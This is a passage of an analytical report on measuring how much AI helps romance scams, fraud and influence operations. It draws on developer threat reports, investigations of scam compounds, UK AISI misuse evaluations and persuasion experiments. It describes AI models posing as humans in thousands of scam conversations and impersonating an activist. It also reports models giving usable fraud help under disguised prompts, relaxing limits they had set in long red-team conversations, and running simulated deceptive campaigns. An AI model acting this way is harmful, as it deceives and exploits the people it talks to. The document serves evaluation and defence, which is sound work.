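Victims often can't tell whether a scam was automated, so evidence of automation has to come mostly from other sources. Seized devices may contain drafts and prompts, platforms can see when accounts send messages, and AI developers have usage logs. In one operation, according to KSL, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 people in contact with them. No complaint database has a count of people contacted that could serve as a denominator. Investigators should record "no evidence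 found" separately from "not checked", because otherwise a rise in AI cases could simply mean that more investigators had checked for AI.

Agencies would only need to do all this for a sample of the million complaints they receive each year. An evaluator would probably learn more about relationship length and personas from detailed interviews with a few hundred randomly chosen complainants, repeated every year with the same questions, than from another column in the national totals. The interviews wouldn't cover people who never complain, so agencies would also need to survey the general public to estimate the reporting rate.

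US agencies are some way from agreeing on even basic counts of scams. Bagdoyan reports that the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau develop a common definition of scams and a single national estimate that allows for unreported cases. The FBI rejected both recommendations. It argued that the agencies have different legal mandates, and that those with statistical or consumer protection duties are better placed to produce the estimate.

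## What documented AI-assisted operations show

Fraud statistics measure losses but don't show which tools the operators used. Investigations of individual campaigns can show in detail what scammers or propagandists did with an AI model, but investigators seldom learn how much money or influence a campaign gained, and they almost never learn what the same people would have achieved without the model.

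### A dating-app network with 4,700 personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the case closest to full labour substitution. A China-based studio used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, and estimated the traffic at roughly 2.36 million messages. KSL's press report gave the same figures for personas and people.

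That is an average of 94 messages per person (2,360,000 / 25,000), or just under 7 a day. It is an upper limit because 25,000 is the minimum number of people. The average is also per person, not per relationship. If the typical user chatted with five personas, each conversation had only about 19 messages in two weeks, which is closer to small talk than to courtship. Anthropic doesn't report how the messages were spread across users, so we can't tell from the totals how many people formed a lasting attachment.

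The totals are more informative about labour. The personas handled about 169,000 messages a day. Someone who typed one message a minute for a 12-hour shift would send 720, so the studio would have needed about 230 people working every day to match that volume (or about half that, if the total includes the users' own messages). The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had a similar number of people doing contact and trust-building.

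This estimate does not establish an uplift of 230 workers. The typing speed is a guess, and operators who already had an older model drafting their replies would work faster. More importantly, nobody knows what the studio would have done without Claude. It might have hired 230 people, in which case Claude mostly saved it wages, or it might have run a much smaller business with fewer victims.

About a quarter of the profiles that users swiped through belonged to gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, call and follow-back. The workers made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude couldn't do, and this helped convince users that the app was genuine. When a worker chatted by text, a smaller model from another developer suggested three replies. The worker tapped one, and that choice took priority over any automatic reply from Claude. The network therefore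 combined people assisted by a model with a model working alone, two conditions that an experiment would keep apart.

The studio's operation also made money differently from a romance-baiting scam. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches, and bought more with in-app coins. There was no fake investment and no handover to senior staff. The studio gained from every extra message, while a romance-baiting team keeps the conversation going in order to take the victim's money at the end. The case is strong evidence that a model can keep thousands of people talking in a real commercial operation, but it doesn't show whether those people would have sent their savings to a trading platform. Anthropic gives no figure for what they spent.

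### A hundred chats a shift

The Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), based on its investigation with the documentary series FRONTLINE, describes how supervisors in a Myanmar scam compound gave Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil four days to make each target fall in love. He played Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and said he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, using software built on American AI models.

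Most of the 50,000 people he targeted probably received an opening message and little else. If he worked 30 shifts in the month and chatted with 100 new people on each, he would have chatted with 3,000 people, or 6% of those he targeted. If he kept each conversation going for the full four days, he would have had time for only about 750, or 1.5%. Both shares could be somewhat higher, since the figure given was "more than 100."

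The operator's hundred chats a shift seem like a lot compared with the dozens of conversations that operators in other accounts handled at once, but the software may not explain the difference. His supervisors patrolled the desks with electric batons, and a four-day courtship leaves an operator less to remember than an eight-week one. There is no record of how many people he could have handled without the software.

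The functions of such software are better documented. AP worked with C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, whose analyst Di Girolamo examined two sets of tools named by scam workers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One of them, KT Smart Translation, translates chats in more than 100 languages using four services, including ChatGPT and Google Translate. Its role-play chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, stores what the operator tells it about a profession and suggests replies that fit the persona.

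Other functions help managers more than operators. Overseers can read KT's chat logs in Chinese, whatever the language of the conversation. A program from the other set, CloudSeven, takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and uses AI to write reports on their behaviour. A companion program, SCRM Champion, drafts automatic replies and tracks changes of mood in targets' messages. Closer supervision could raise an operator's output without improving the messages, and an experiment that tested only the messages would not measure that gain.

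Di Girolamo could see only part of the tools' code, and encryption hid which OpenAI models SCRM Champion used. AP notes that the software also has legitimate uses. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that scammers who had bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars, but that figure is their whole income, not just the part that AI added.

Translation is probably the clearest gain. Koorimannil, whose native language is Malayalam, wrote to a tailor in Kurdistan and a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, and few compounds could have staffed both conversations with native speakers. But much of this gain may predate chatbots. Google Translate has been free for years, and the makers of KT offered it alongside ChatGPT. The relevant baseline for a new model is therefore an operator who already has ordinary machine translation.

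### How scammers use models now

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported daily ChatGPT use. In a random sample, that would imply a true share of at least about 90%. The uncertainty is larger here because the insiders were not randomly sampled, and those from the same compound would have used the same tools. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) provides some independent support. In it, a Kenyan man held in KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, recalled a room of hundreds of forced workers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans.

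Gressel and colleagues sorted uses of AI into routine ones, described by at least 75% of the 34 insiders, and emerging ones, described by fewer than 35%. Operators routinely pasted text into a model to translate it, improve its tone or draft a reply from the chat history, and used face-swapping software in short video calls. The emerging uses included generating varied opening messages and having a model answer several targets at once, so that one operator could handle more of them. By 2025, most of these teams were using models to write better messages and save a little time on each. Having a model answer several targets at once, the use most likely to multiply capacity, was still at the trial stage.

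None of the insiders described a scam in which a model did all the trust-building. They said this was because coerced labour was cheaper than model access. That explanation applies to an API (the connection that lets software call a model automatically), but not to pasting messages into a chat window, which some operators could do for free. By April 2026, the dating-app studio evidently found it worthwhile to let Claude hold most of its conversations. But its costs for both model access and labour differed from a compound's, because it bought access through resellers and would otherwise have had to pay gig workers.

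OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of the scam activity the company disrupted added AI to existing methods, mainly to translate and to write messages and social media posts. A team probably based in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for biographies of fake investment experts, then pasted in targets' messages and had it write replies in character. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. Requests for advice were rarer, though one group, probably in Nigeria, asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with advertisements.

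One of the Cambodian operations used several personas on the same target. People who joined its WhatsApp group found half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors of varying confidence. The scammers had written the whole discussion and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Scammers staged group conversations before AI, but a model lets one person write every part in a language they may not speak.

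OpenAI's finding about existing methods describes where AI helps. How much it helps remains unknown, so the finding is not evidence of low uplift. A model that made an old method twice as productive would matter more than one that enabled a new method nobody wanted to use.

OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. If so, its help to potential victims offsets some of the harm it does by helping scammers. But the ratio compares numbers of uses, not money lost or saved. Someone might ask about a text message they would have deleted anyway, while a single session in a scam compound might produce replies to 20 targets. The estimate of scammers' use also depends on how much scamming OpenAI recognises.

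OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) provides a rarer kind of evidence, about attempts that failed. It describes a group, apparently in Cambodia, that looked for men over 40, often doctors, by replying to their posts about golf. The operators pasted targets' answers into ChatGPT for translation, so OpenAI could see some targets call the conversation a scam or demand to be left alone. Other conversations mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had paid. Evaluators could use logs like these to estimate a rough failure rate for AI-assisted scams, but to estimate uplift they would also need the failure rate of scammers using older tools.

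### Bots for hire and remote workers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered several AI models to people running romance scams. The existence of such a business is evidence that scammers want these models, though the figure counts customers rather than victims, and some may have been curious or trying it once. The sellers advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning that it was good with emotions, which suggests that at least the sellers thought warmth, and not only fluent translation, would attract buyers.

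In the boldest claim about uplift in the 2025 cases, Anthropic concluded that North Korean workers who got remote jobs at technology companies under false identities seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. About 80% of the group's use of Claude was consistent with having a job, so most of the help came after hiring, when the workers had to do real work every day under their false identities.

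If Anthropic is right, these workers had almost no chance of keeping such a job without AI, and kept one with it, which would be a very large uplift. Their questions, such as how to use Outlook and what a smiley meant, suggest that they depended on AI. But people ask a chatbot about what they don't know, and the logs don't record what these workers did without asking. Workers who needed less help would also have been harder to notice. The uplift from Claude in particular may have been small, because the workers could have asked another chatbot the same questions.

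### Speed, scale and depth

In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm a malicious actor causes with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. It introduces these measures for cyberattacks and gives no formula for them. In a long-running scam, speed could mean the time from first contact to handover, scale could mean the number of relationships, and depth could mean how much each target trusts the persona or reveals to it.

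Anthropic's numbers mostly cover what happened when attackers used AI. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Measuring uplift would require knowing how long a similar attacker with older tools would have taken, which Anthropic doesn't report. Its statement that campaigns of this kind used to require many skilled operators is probably a reasonable expert judgement, but not a measurement.

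Gains in speed and scale can also overlap. An operator who holds 20 relationships at a time and spends eight weeks on each completes 20 × 52 / 8 = 130 a year. At four weeks each, the same operator completes 260. An evaluator who reported that AI had made the scam twice as fast and had doubled the number of targets would be counting one gain twice.

The most detailed evidence of depth comes from an impersonation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know about the impersonation. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 144 hours just to read those messages, so using AI almost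 certainly saved some labour. Anthropic has no evidence on whether the profiles made anyone easier to persuade.

In another operation, a group aligned with the Chinese government tried over several days to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur military units. None of the operators appears to have known Arabic. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated replies as they came in, and reviewed the operators' approach in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. Without a model, they would have needed a willing interpreter, so this is a more convincing case of uplift than most. It shows that the operators could hold the conversations, but not that they recruited anyone.

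The share of the work a model does is a poor guide to the resulting harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. A campaign that has a model write 90% of its messages could therefore get less uplift than one that uses a model for only a few difficult replies.

### Large output and small audiences

Investigators often rate political campaigns by how far their material spreads. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed six categories for researchers who can see only a campaign's public posts, not what it is trying to achieve. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform, while a Category Two operation reaches either one community on several platforms or several communities on one. The higher categories cover wider spread, including into the mainstream media, and the top category covers a policy response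 or a call to violence.

Influence operations with many accounts often receive low impact ratings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a company selling political influence that used Claude to run more than a hundred social media personas for its clients. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a network of roughly 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, which an Istanbul technology company ran mainly to influence politics in Malaysia. The network used census and voter data to tailor its messages to all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic rated it Category Two because it found no sign that real communities had picked up the material.

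The higher figures on the operators' own dashboard, including millions of views for one senior official's account, may not reflect real readers, because the dashboard let operators choose how many artificial views an account should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account, which a thousand fake accounts could supply with 1,000 views each, without any Malaysian reading a post. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a similar gap between activity and audience in a Chinese-origin network, which posted large volumes of comments on several platforms but often received replies and reposts only from its own accounts. A French-run network of about 70 false news sites published at least 8,913 articles and also stayed in Category Two.

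A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material that a radio station broadcast every day on FM. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Four, the highest rating among its influence cases. The rating reflects the whole campaign, including the audience it had before it used AI. The station's listeners would have heard Russian talking points even if people had written every script, so a campaign's category isn't evidence for or against uplift.

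Low ratings are also partly a result of enforcement. Anthropic says that it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. If a network loses its accounts in its third week, nobody can observe how many people it would have reached by its thirtieth, so its low rating may reflect how quickly investigators acted more than how weak the model was.

The ratings also depend partly on judgement. Anthropic placed a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on many channels across several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. The case is hard to distinguish from the Malaysian one, which Anthropic put one category lower. Having two people rate each case independently, as researchers do with interviews, would show how much the categories depend on the rater.

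The Breakout Scale fits poorly with campaigns that depend on relationships. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in targets' behaviour. That makes it practical, but changing targets' behaviour is the aim of a long-running deception. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and has limits for others. The impersonation of the Iranian activist was rated only Category Two, yet a few private conversations could put people inside Iran in serious danger without producing anything public.

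SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) takes the stricter view that influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in how people behave, compared with how they would probably have behaved without the campaign. That standard measures the effect of the whole campaign. A model's uplift would be only the part of that effect that the same operators couldn't have achieved with older tools.

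### What developers can't see

Most of these cases come from companies examining how their own products were used. Anthropic says that it cannot directly see an influence operation after the material goes live, and that it then relies on public sources and other companies' data. It also sees only part of the preparation. The dating-app studio used models from several developers for different jobs, and CloudSeven's code can call more than 20 models and providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier.

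Such overlaps make totals unreliable, because two companies may each report half of one campaign as a separate case. They also matter for measuring uplift. If a group loses access to one model and carries on with another, neither model adds much over the best alternative, even if AI as a whole adds a great deal. A developer could work with its competitors to track what groups do after they are banned. If a group's output fell by half after it switched models, the drop would give an estimate of how much the first model had added over the second, though the disruption of losing its accounts would cause part of the fall.

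The published cases are also a selected group. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as notable and novel rather than typical. Even before anyone chooses what to publish, investigators are more likely to detect some campaigns than others. Suppose that 90 small campaigns each have a 1% chance of detection and 10 large ones each have a 50% chance. Investigators would expect to find about one small campaign and five large ones. Large campaigns would then make up about 85% of detected cases but only 10% of all campaigns.

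Selection can also hide serious cases. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't appear in any developer's logs, and careful operators who spread their work over many accounts may look like ordinary users. So the reports probably exaggerate how dramatic the average misuse is, but the worst cases may be more serious than any they describe. AP's investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers. Its sources may be unrepresentative in a different way, because people who have left a compound or leak its files may well have had worse experiences than those who stay. Developers, insiders and journalists all describe everyday use of ChatGPT for translation and drafting, and their agreement makes that finding much more reliable than any single count.

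The dating-app studio's records might come closest to a real comparison of AI with human workers. Users swiped through a single feed, couldn't tell Claude's personas from gig workers, and paid for messages in coins. The software also recorded which users had begun to suspect a bot. If investigators obtained the records, they could compare spending and suspicion for the two kinds of profile. Claude's personas filled about 75% of the feed, so if they brought in only 50% of the coins, each would have earned, on average, a third as much as a worker's profile.

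The comparison would be imperfect because the workers had a model suggesting their replies and could offer video calls. The studio may also have shown the workers' profiles to particular users, such as those who had grown suspicious, rather than to users chosen at random. But the comparison would cover thousands of paying users and two ways of running the same scam, and investigators could limit it to conversations in which nobody asked for a call.

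## Testing whether a model helps plan and prepare a fraud

Investigations of real frauds come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. A quicker test is to pose as a fraudster, ask the model for help and grade its answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this on a large scale in the study by Mai and colleagues. UK AISI summarises the results in *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*. The study covers information help, meaning the models advise and draft but never talk to a target.

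### Nine tasks and 20,088 responses

Mai and colleagues tested models with what they call long-form tasks, each a series of requests like those someone might make while planning a real fraud. They wrote tasks for a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Each scenario has versions for a person without technical skills, a technically skilled person and an organised group.

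Each of the nine tasks has twelve prompts, an average of two for each of the six stages of a fraud: planning, gathering intelligence, preparing false material, engaging the target, avoiding detection and scaling up. The researchers fixed the prompts in advance, so a model that refuses the first request gets the same second request as a model that answers it.

The researchers ran the tasks on 14 models, several at more than one setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. Two were "uncensored" open-weight models, which someone had retrained to largely undo their safety training. They collected 20,088 responses, or 186 for each of the 108 prompts.

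Police specialists and policy officials reviewed the work in workshops. They compared the six stages with their experience of fraud, suggested constraints for each adversary and checked that the follow-up requests resembled what a real fraudster would ask next. They also supplied examples for the scoring scales and scored some responses. Their involvement makes the tasks more credible than a set written by AI researchers alone. But police mostly know the frauds that reach them, so the tasks probably represent established methods better than new ones that AI might make possible.

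### Two scales for one answer

Each response received two scores, both on a six-level scale. Actionability is how directly someone could use the response in a fraud. Information access is how much better the response gathers relevant information than a basic web search. A refusal scores 1 on both scales, and a 2 means the response offers roughly what anyone could find online.

In an invented, harmless example, someone asks a model for help with a charity quiz night. Advice to vary the topics and book a room early might score a 2 on actionability. A timetable with every job in order might score a 3, and 40 finished questions with an answer sheet might score a 4. A list of popular quiz topics might score a 2 on information access, while an answer that pulled together the local licensing rules, room prices and dates of competing events might score a 3.

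The two scores can differ for the same answer. The 40 questions are ready to use but contain nothing hard to find. The licensing rules save hours of searching, but the organiser still has to write the quiz. The levels also only rank answers, so the step from 3 to 4 may not help a fraudster as much as the step from 1 to 2, and a model that averages 3 isn't necessarily twice as useful as one that averages 1.5.

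### What the models provided

On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 2 or below and 5.6% scored 4 or above, which leaves 5.9% at level 3. On information access, only 67.5% scored 2 or below. UK AISI reports that 5 to 7% of responses looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, so about a quarter must have scored 3 on information access. UK AISI concludes that the models give limited practical help with fraud. The actionability scores support this well, but the information access scores support it less, because almost a third of responses were judged better than a basic search.

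Among responses from the uncensored models, 22.5% scored 4 or above on actionability, four times the overall rate of 5.6%. UK AISI's claim that the high-scoring cases were "almost entirely concentrated" in open-weight models with weak or missing safeguards doesn't fit the numbers. The two uncensored models account for 2 of about 30 combinations of model and setting. If each combination received the same number of prompts, high-scoring responses from the uncensored models made up about 2/30 × 22.5% = 1.5% of all responses, or roughly a quarter of the 5.6%. Even if every model had counted equally regardless of its settings, their share would have been only 57%. Removing both uncensored models from circulation would therefore probably have left most of the usable answers in place.

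Disguising the purpose of a request increased the help models gave by an average of 0.86 levels on actionability and 1.20 on information access. For disguised requests, average actionability ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral Medium, an ordinary commercial model, had the highest average for information access, at 3.11.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, outscored far more capable ones mainly because it refused less often. A capable model that refuses gets the same score as a model that knows nothing. UK AISI concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk of misuse, which is a fair reading for the models as released. But the most capable models were also among those that refused most, so their capability had little chance to affect the scores. The study doesn't show how much help a leading model would give if someone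 removed its safety training.

The type of fraud mattered less than the choice of model. When the requests were openly malicious, the romance scam averaged 1.46 on actionability and 1.35 on information access. Chief-executive fraud averaged higher (1.62 and 1.53) and identity theft lower (1.17 and 1.25). Requests for help with a dating profile are usually innocent, and Mai and colleagues suggest that models are worse at separating legitimate from harmful requests when the subject is social manipulation.

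The type of adversary made almost no difference. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the gap between the most and least helpful AI models was 4.82 for actionability, while the gap between adversaries was 0.35. So the models gave similar answers to all three adversaries, though the three wouldn't necessarily gain equally from them.

UK AISI also reports that models with extended reasoning did not tend to give more help than other models. Within the six models that could reason at length, however, Mai and colleagues found that responses with more reasoning gave more help on both scales. This could easily be because refusing a request takes much less reasoning than answering it. Longer reasoning might also make a model less likely to refuse, and in one case a model did refuse a request on one run and answer it on another.

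### How far to trust the grades

A language model graded the 20,088 responses because there were too many for the experts. Mai and colleagues found that its scores correlated strongly with those of human raters for actionability but agreed less well for information access. This difference makes sense because a rater can see from an answer whether it is ready to use, but to score information access the rater also has to imagine what a web search would have found.

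The experts relied on their own sense of what was easy to find online, and nobody ran the searches to check. Mai and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. It could be fixed fairly cheaply by giving volunteers a search engine and an hour for each of the nine tasks, then having raters score their notes on the same scales without knowing who or what produced them. A model that scored 2 would provide some uplift if the volunteers averaged 1.5, but would be worse than searching if they averaged 2.5.

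Even a strong correlation doesn't guarantee accurate percentages. If experts gave three answers scores of 2, 3 and 4 and the grader gave them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect, but the grader would miss the one answer that the experts scored 4 or above. High scores are also rare, so even a small error rate can account for many of them. If the grader caught every answer that deserved a 4 or above but also gave that score to 3% of the answers that didn't, about half of the 5.6% would be mistakes. Mai and colleagues accept that some of the high scores may be errors of this kind.

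Grading can be awkward when a reply mixes a warning with usable advice. Asked about dating profiles, an uncensored model warned the user not to invent a fake persona, but its reply still scored 4 on actionability because the rest of it was usable. The score seems right, since a fraudster can ignore a warning, but a grader that looked mainly for disapproval would have missed that the reply was usable. There are only about 1,100 high-scoring responses, so experts could settle most doubts about the top of the scale by rereading all of them and a random sample of the others.

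The results may also be less precise than they appear. Mai and colleagues give a 94% credible interval of 88.3% to 88.7% for the share of low actionability scores. But all the responses are to the same 108 prompts, and if one model refuses a prompt, others are likely to refuse it too. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.05, the 20,088 responses would provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and the interval, which applies only to these three frauds, would be several times wider.

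### What fixed prompts leave out

Fixed prompts allow fair comparisons between models and can be reused on next year's models. But a real fraudster who gets a refusal will rephrase the request, try another model or ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5.6% chance of a high-scoring answer, ten attempts would produce at least one 44% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests would fail every time. Still, a fraudster needs only one good plan, so the best of several answers matters more than the average.

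The scores also apply to single responses, while a fraudster needs answers that work together. Twelve answers that each score 3 could form a workable plan or contradict one another. Experts would be able to tell which if they graded the whole conversation as well as each reply.

A high score isn't a measure of harm either. A finished dating profile might score a 4 but save an operator only ten minutes. Nobody in the study used the answers, so we don't know whether a plan that scored 4 would have deceived more people than one that scored 2. The test also doesn't measure labour substitution, so a low score doesn't rule it out.

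The study covered only text, so it leaves out tools such as face-swapping software. UK AISI notes that uplift from images, audio and video may differ. The models in the study are also no longer current (the newest Claude model was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025), so the best evidence on current models comes from developers' own tests.

### Developers' tests with a simulated user

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes tests in which a simulated user adapts each message to the tested model's last reply. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of the user's harmful goal and tactics, and an older Claude model plays the user.

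The September 2026 card introduced a set of these tests for influence operations. It has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, including requests to create networks of invented citizens and to profile dissidents. Many of the requests look like ordinary office work, such as editing copy or sorting posts, and the user's deceptive purpose emerges gradually. These conversations are much closer to the cases in Anthropic's threat reports than blunt requests for propaganda would be. The tests that Anthropic describes in most detail for campaigns of this kind cover influence operations and elections, not romance scams.

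Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, and it counts partial help as harmful. This is a much stricter measure than UK AISI's average. A model with an independent 99% chance of responding appropriately to each message would get through a 20-message conversation without a lapse only 82% of the time. Similarly, in the elections tests, Mythos 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.67% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately in only 90% (±5 points) of the longer conversations. The two tests use different requests and grading rules, so conversation length explains only part of the gap.

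These pass rates are useful for finding lapses but are a poor measure of how much a lapse would help anyone. In one conversation, the simulated user asked several times, under different pretexts, for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but in doing so described how someone could put such a list together. Counting refusals would score this conversation as a success, but rating it on a scale like actionability would show how useful the description was.

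The reviewers also found that the model sometimes started helping before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In a long campaign, when a model becomes suspicious may matter as much as whether it does. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to ask about the purpose of a request earlier than previous models did. Counting the harmful steps the model completed before it stopped would be a useful addition.

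The influence-operations test has 160 conversations, so it can detect only fairly large changes. A fall from 90% to 85% would be hard to distinguish from chance, and harder still because the conversations come from only 16 scenarios. Anthropic also ran the tests without the extra safeguards in its products, such as automatic monitoring, so the results describe the model more than the service a fraudster would face.

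### Running a whole campaign in simulation

Anthropic uses a separate test to measure what its models could do if they didn't refuse. It takes a version of each model with reduced safety training and has it run an influence campaign lasting several simulated weeks, on invented social media platforms that ban accounts and limit how fast they can post. One scenario aims to depress turnout for a candidate and the other to inflame divisions within a country. These are the median scores from eight attempts at the highest difficulty, out of a maximum of 32:

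| Model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The versions of these models with full safety training refused the tasks, so a closed model's scores show what adversaries could do with it if its safeguards failed. A similar score for an open-weight model would be closer to a direct estimate of what adversaries could do, because anyone with the skill can retrain it to stop refusing.

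Anthropic compares the results with a threshold it calls Tier 2. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the model had nearly reached the top of the scale and its targets were simulated users played by Claude.

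Both reasons are sound, but neither is reassuring. A model that scores 29.5 out of 32 could be just past the threshold or far beyond it. And if success with simulated users can't show that a model would succeed with people, no score could have shown that it had crossed the threshold. The test is more useful for showing that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, since a model that can't keep a campaign going in a simulation probably couldn't do it on a real platform.

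The scores also lack a baseline, such as the score of a competent team using older tools. Anthropic could get one by asking a few experienced social media managers to run the same simulated campaigns with and without the model, and recording how many hours they spend. If the managers scored 28 without the model, it would add little to the quality of the campaign, although it might still replace most of the team.

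A new model can also be both more willing than its predecessor to help with a campaign and more capable of running one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in the multi-turn conversations about influence operations. With reduced safety training, Opus 5.5 was also better at running the simulated campaigns than the equivalent version of Opus 5, though slightly worse than that of Mythos 5.1. The pass rate alone would not show that each lapse might now be more useful to an adversary.

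Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic test. It would help if Anthropic announced in advance which result would count as crossing Tier 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises the same issue about the biology tests in the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2. Scores on those tests rose again, and Anthropic again judged that they fell short of the next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants to know what higher score would have changed it.

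## Testing trust and compliance with people over several days

Researchers have directly tested whether real people trust a persona played by a model, or do what it asks, which graded answers and simulated campaigns don't show. Most of these experiments end within minutes of the first message.

### One email and one click

Spear phishing means sending a deceptive email written for one particular recipient. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through universities and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of email. Emails adapted from ordinary spam got clicks from 12% of recipients. The rate was 54% both for emails written by human experts and for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that the researchers could correct before sending.

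The last group tests a person working with AI, which many persuasion studies leave out. Checking and correcting an AI email took 2 minutes 41 seconds on average. Researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes, based on timings for four recipients.

The tie at 54% is weaker evidence that AI matches experts. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates could differ by roughly 28 percentage points in either direction. A formatting error also changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Those 11 had a 72% click rate, which leaves 5 clicks from the other 13, or 38%. The comparison also can't separate the effect of who wrote the emails from the effect of tailoring, because the AI tool wrote about each recipient's own work while the experts offered everyone the same research project.

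Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they don't count the time needed to get money from someone after they click. In a romance-baiting scam, most of the work happens during that time.

### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a much larger set of experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI model or a person. The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had helped choose the topics.

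In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

These results don't apply directly to a persona that has to pass as human, because it must write roughly like one. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This restricted version is closer to what a scam could use. The researchers didn't restrict the AI in the donation experiment, so its much larger lead there might or might not hold under the same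 limits.

The conversations were also short, with a median of 14 minutes for policy and 10 for donations. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the donation conversations. Such fading matters less for a scam than for a political campaign, which needs opinions to last until an election. In a scam, the target is still hearing from the persona every day when the request for money comes.

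Neither study measures a lasting relationship. A test that sends one email cannot show whether the recipient would lose interest over the following weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that the effect of repeated conversations is still untested. Their persuaders also did not have to keep an invented history consistent from day to day.

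### A week on WhatsApp

Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day trial, which they describe as the first to study a long-term relationship with a model that people believe is human. They recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks, used four in a pilot and enrolled the other 32. Ten withdrew, which left 22 people (14 women and 8 men) from 12 countries.

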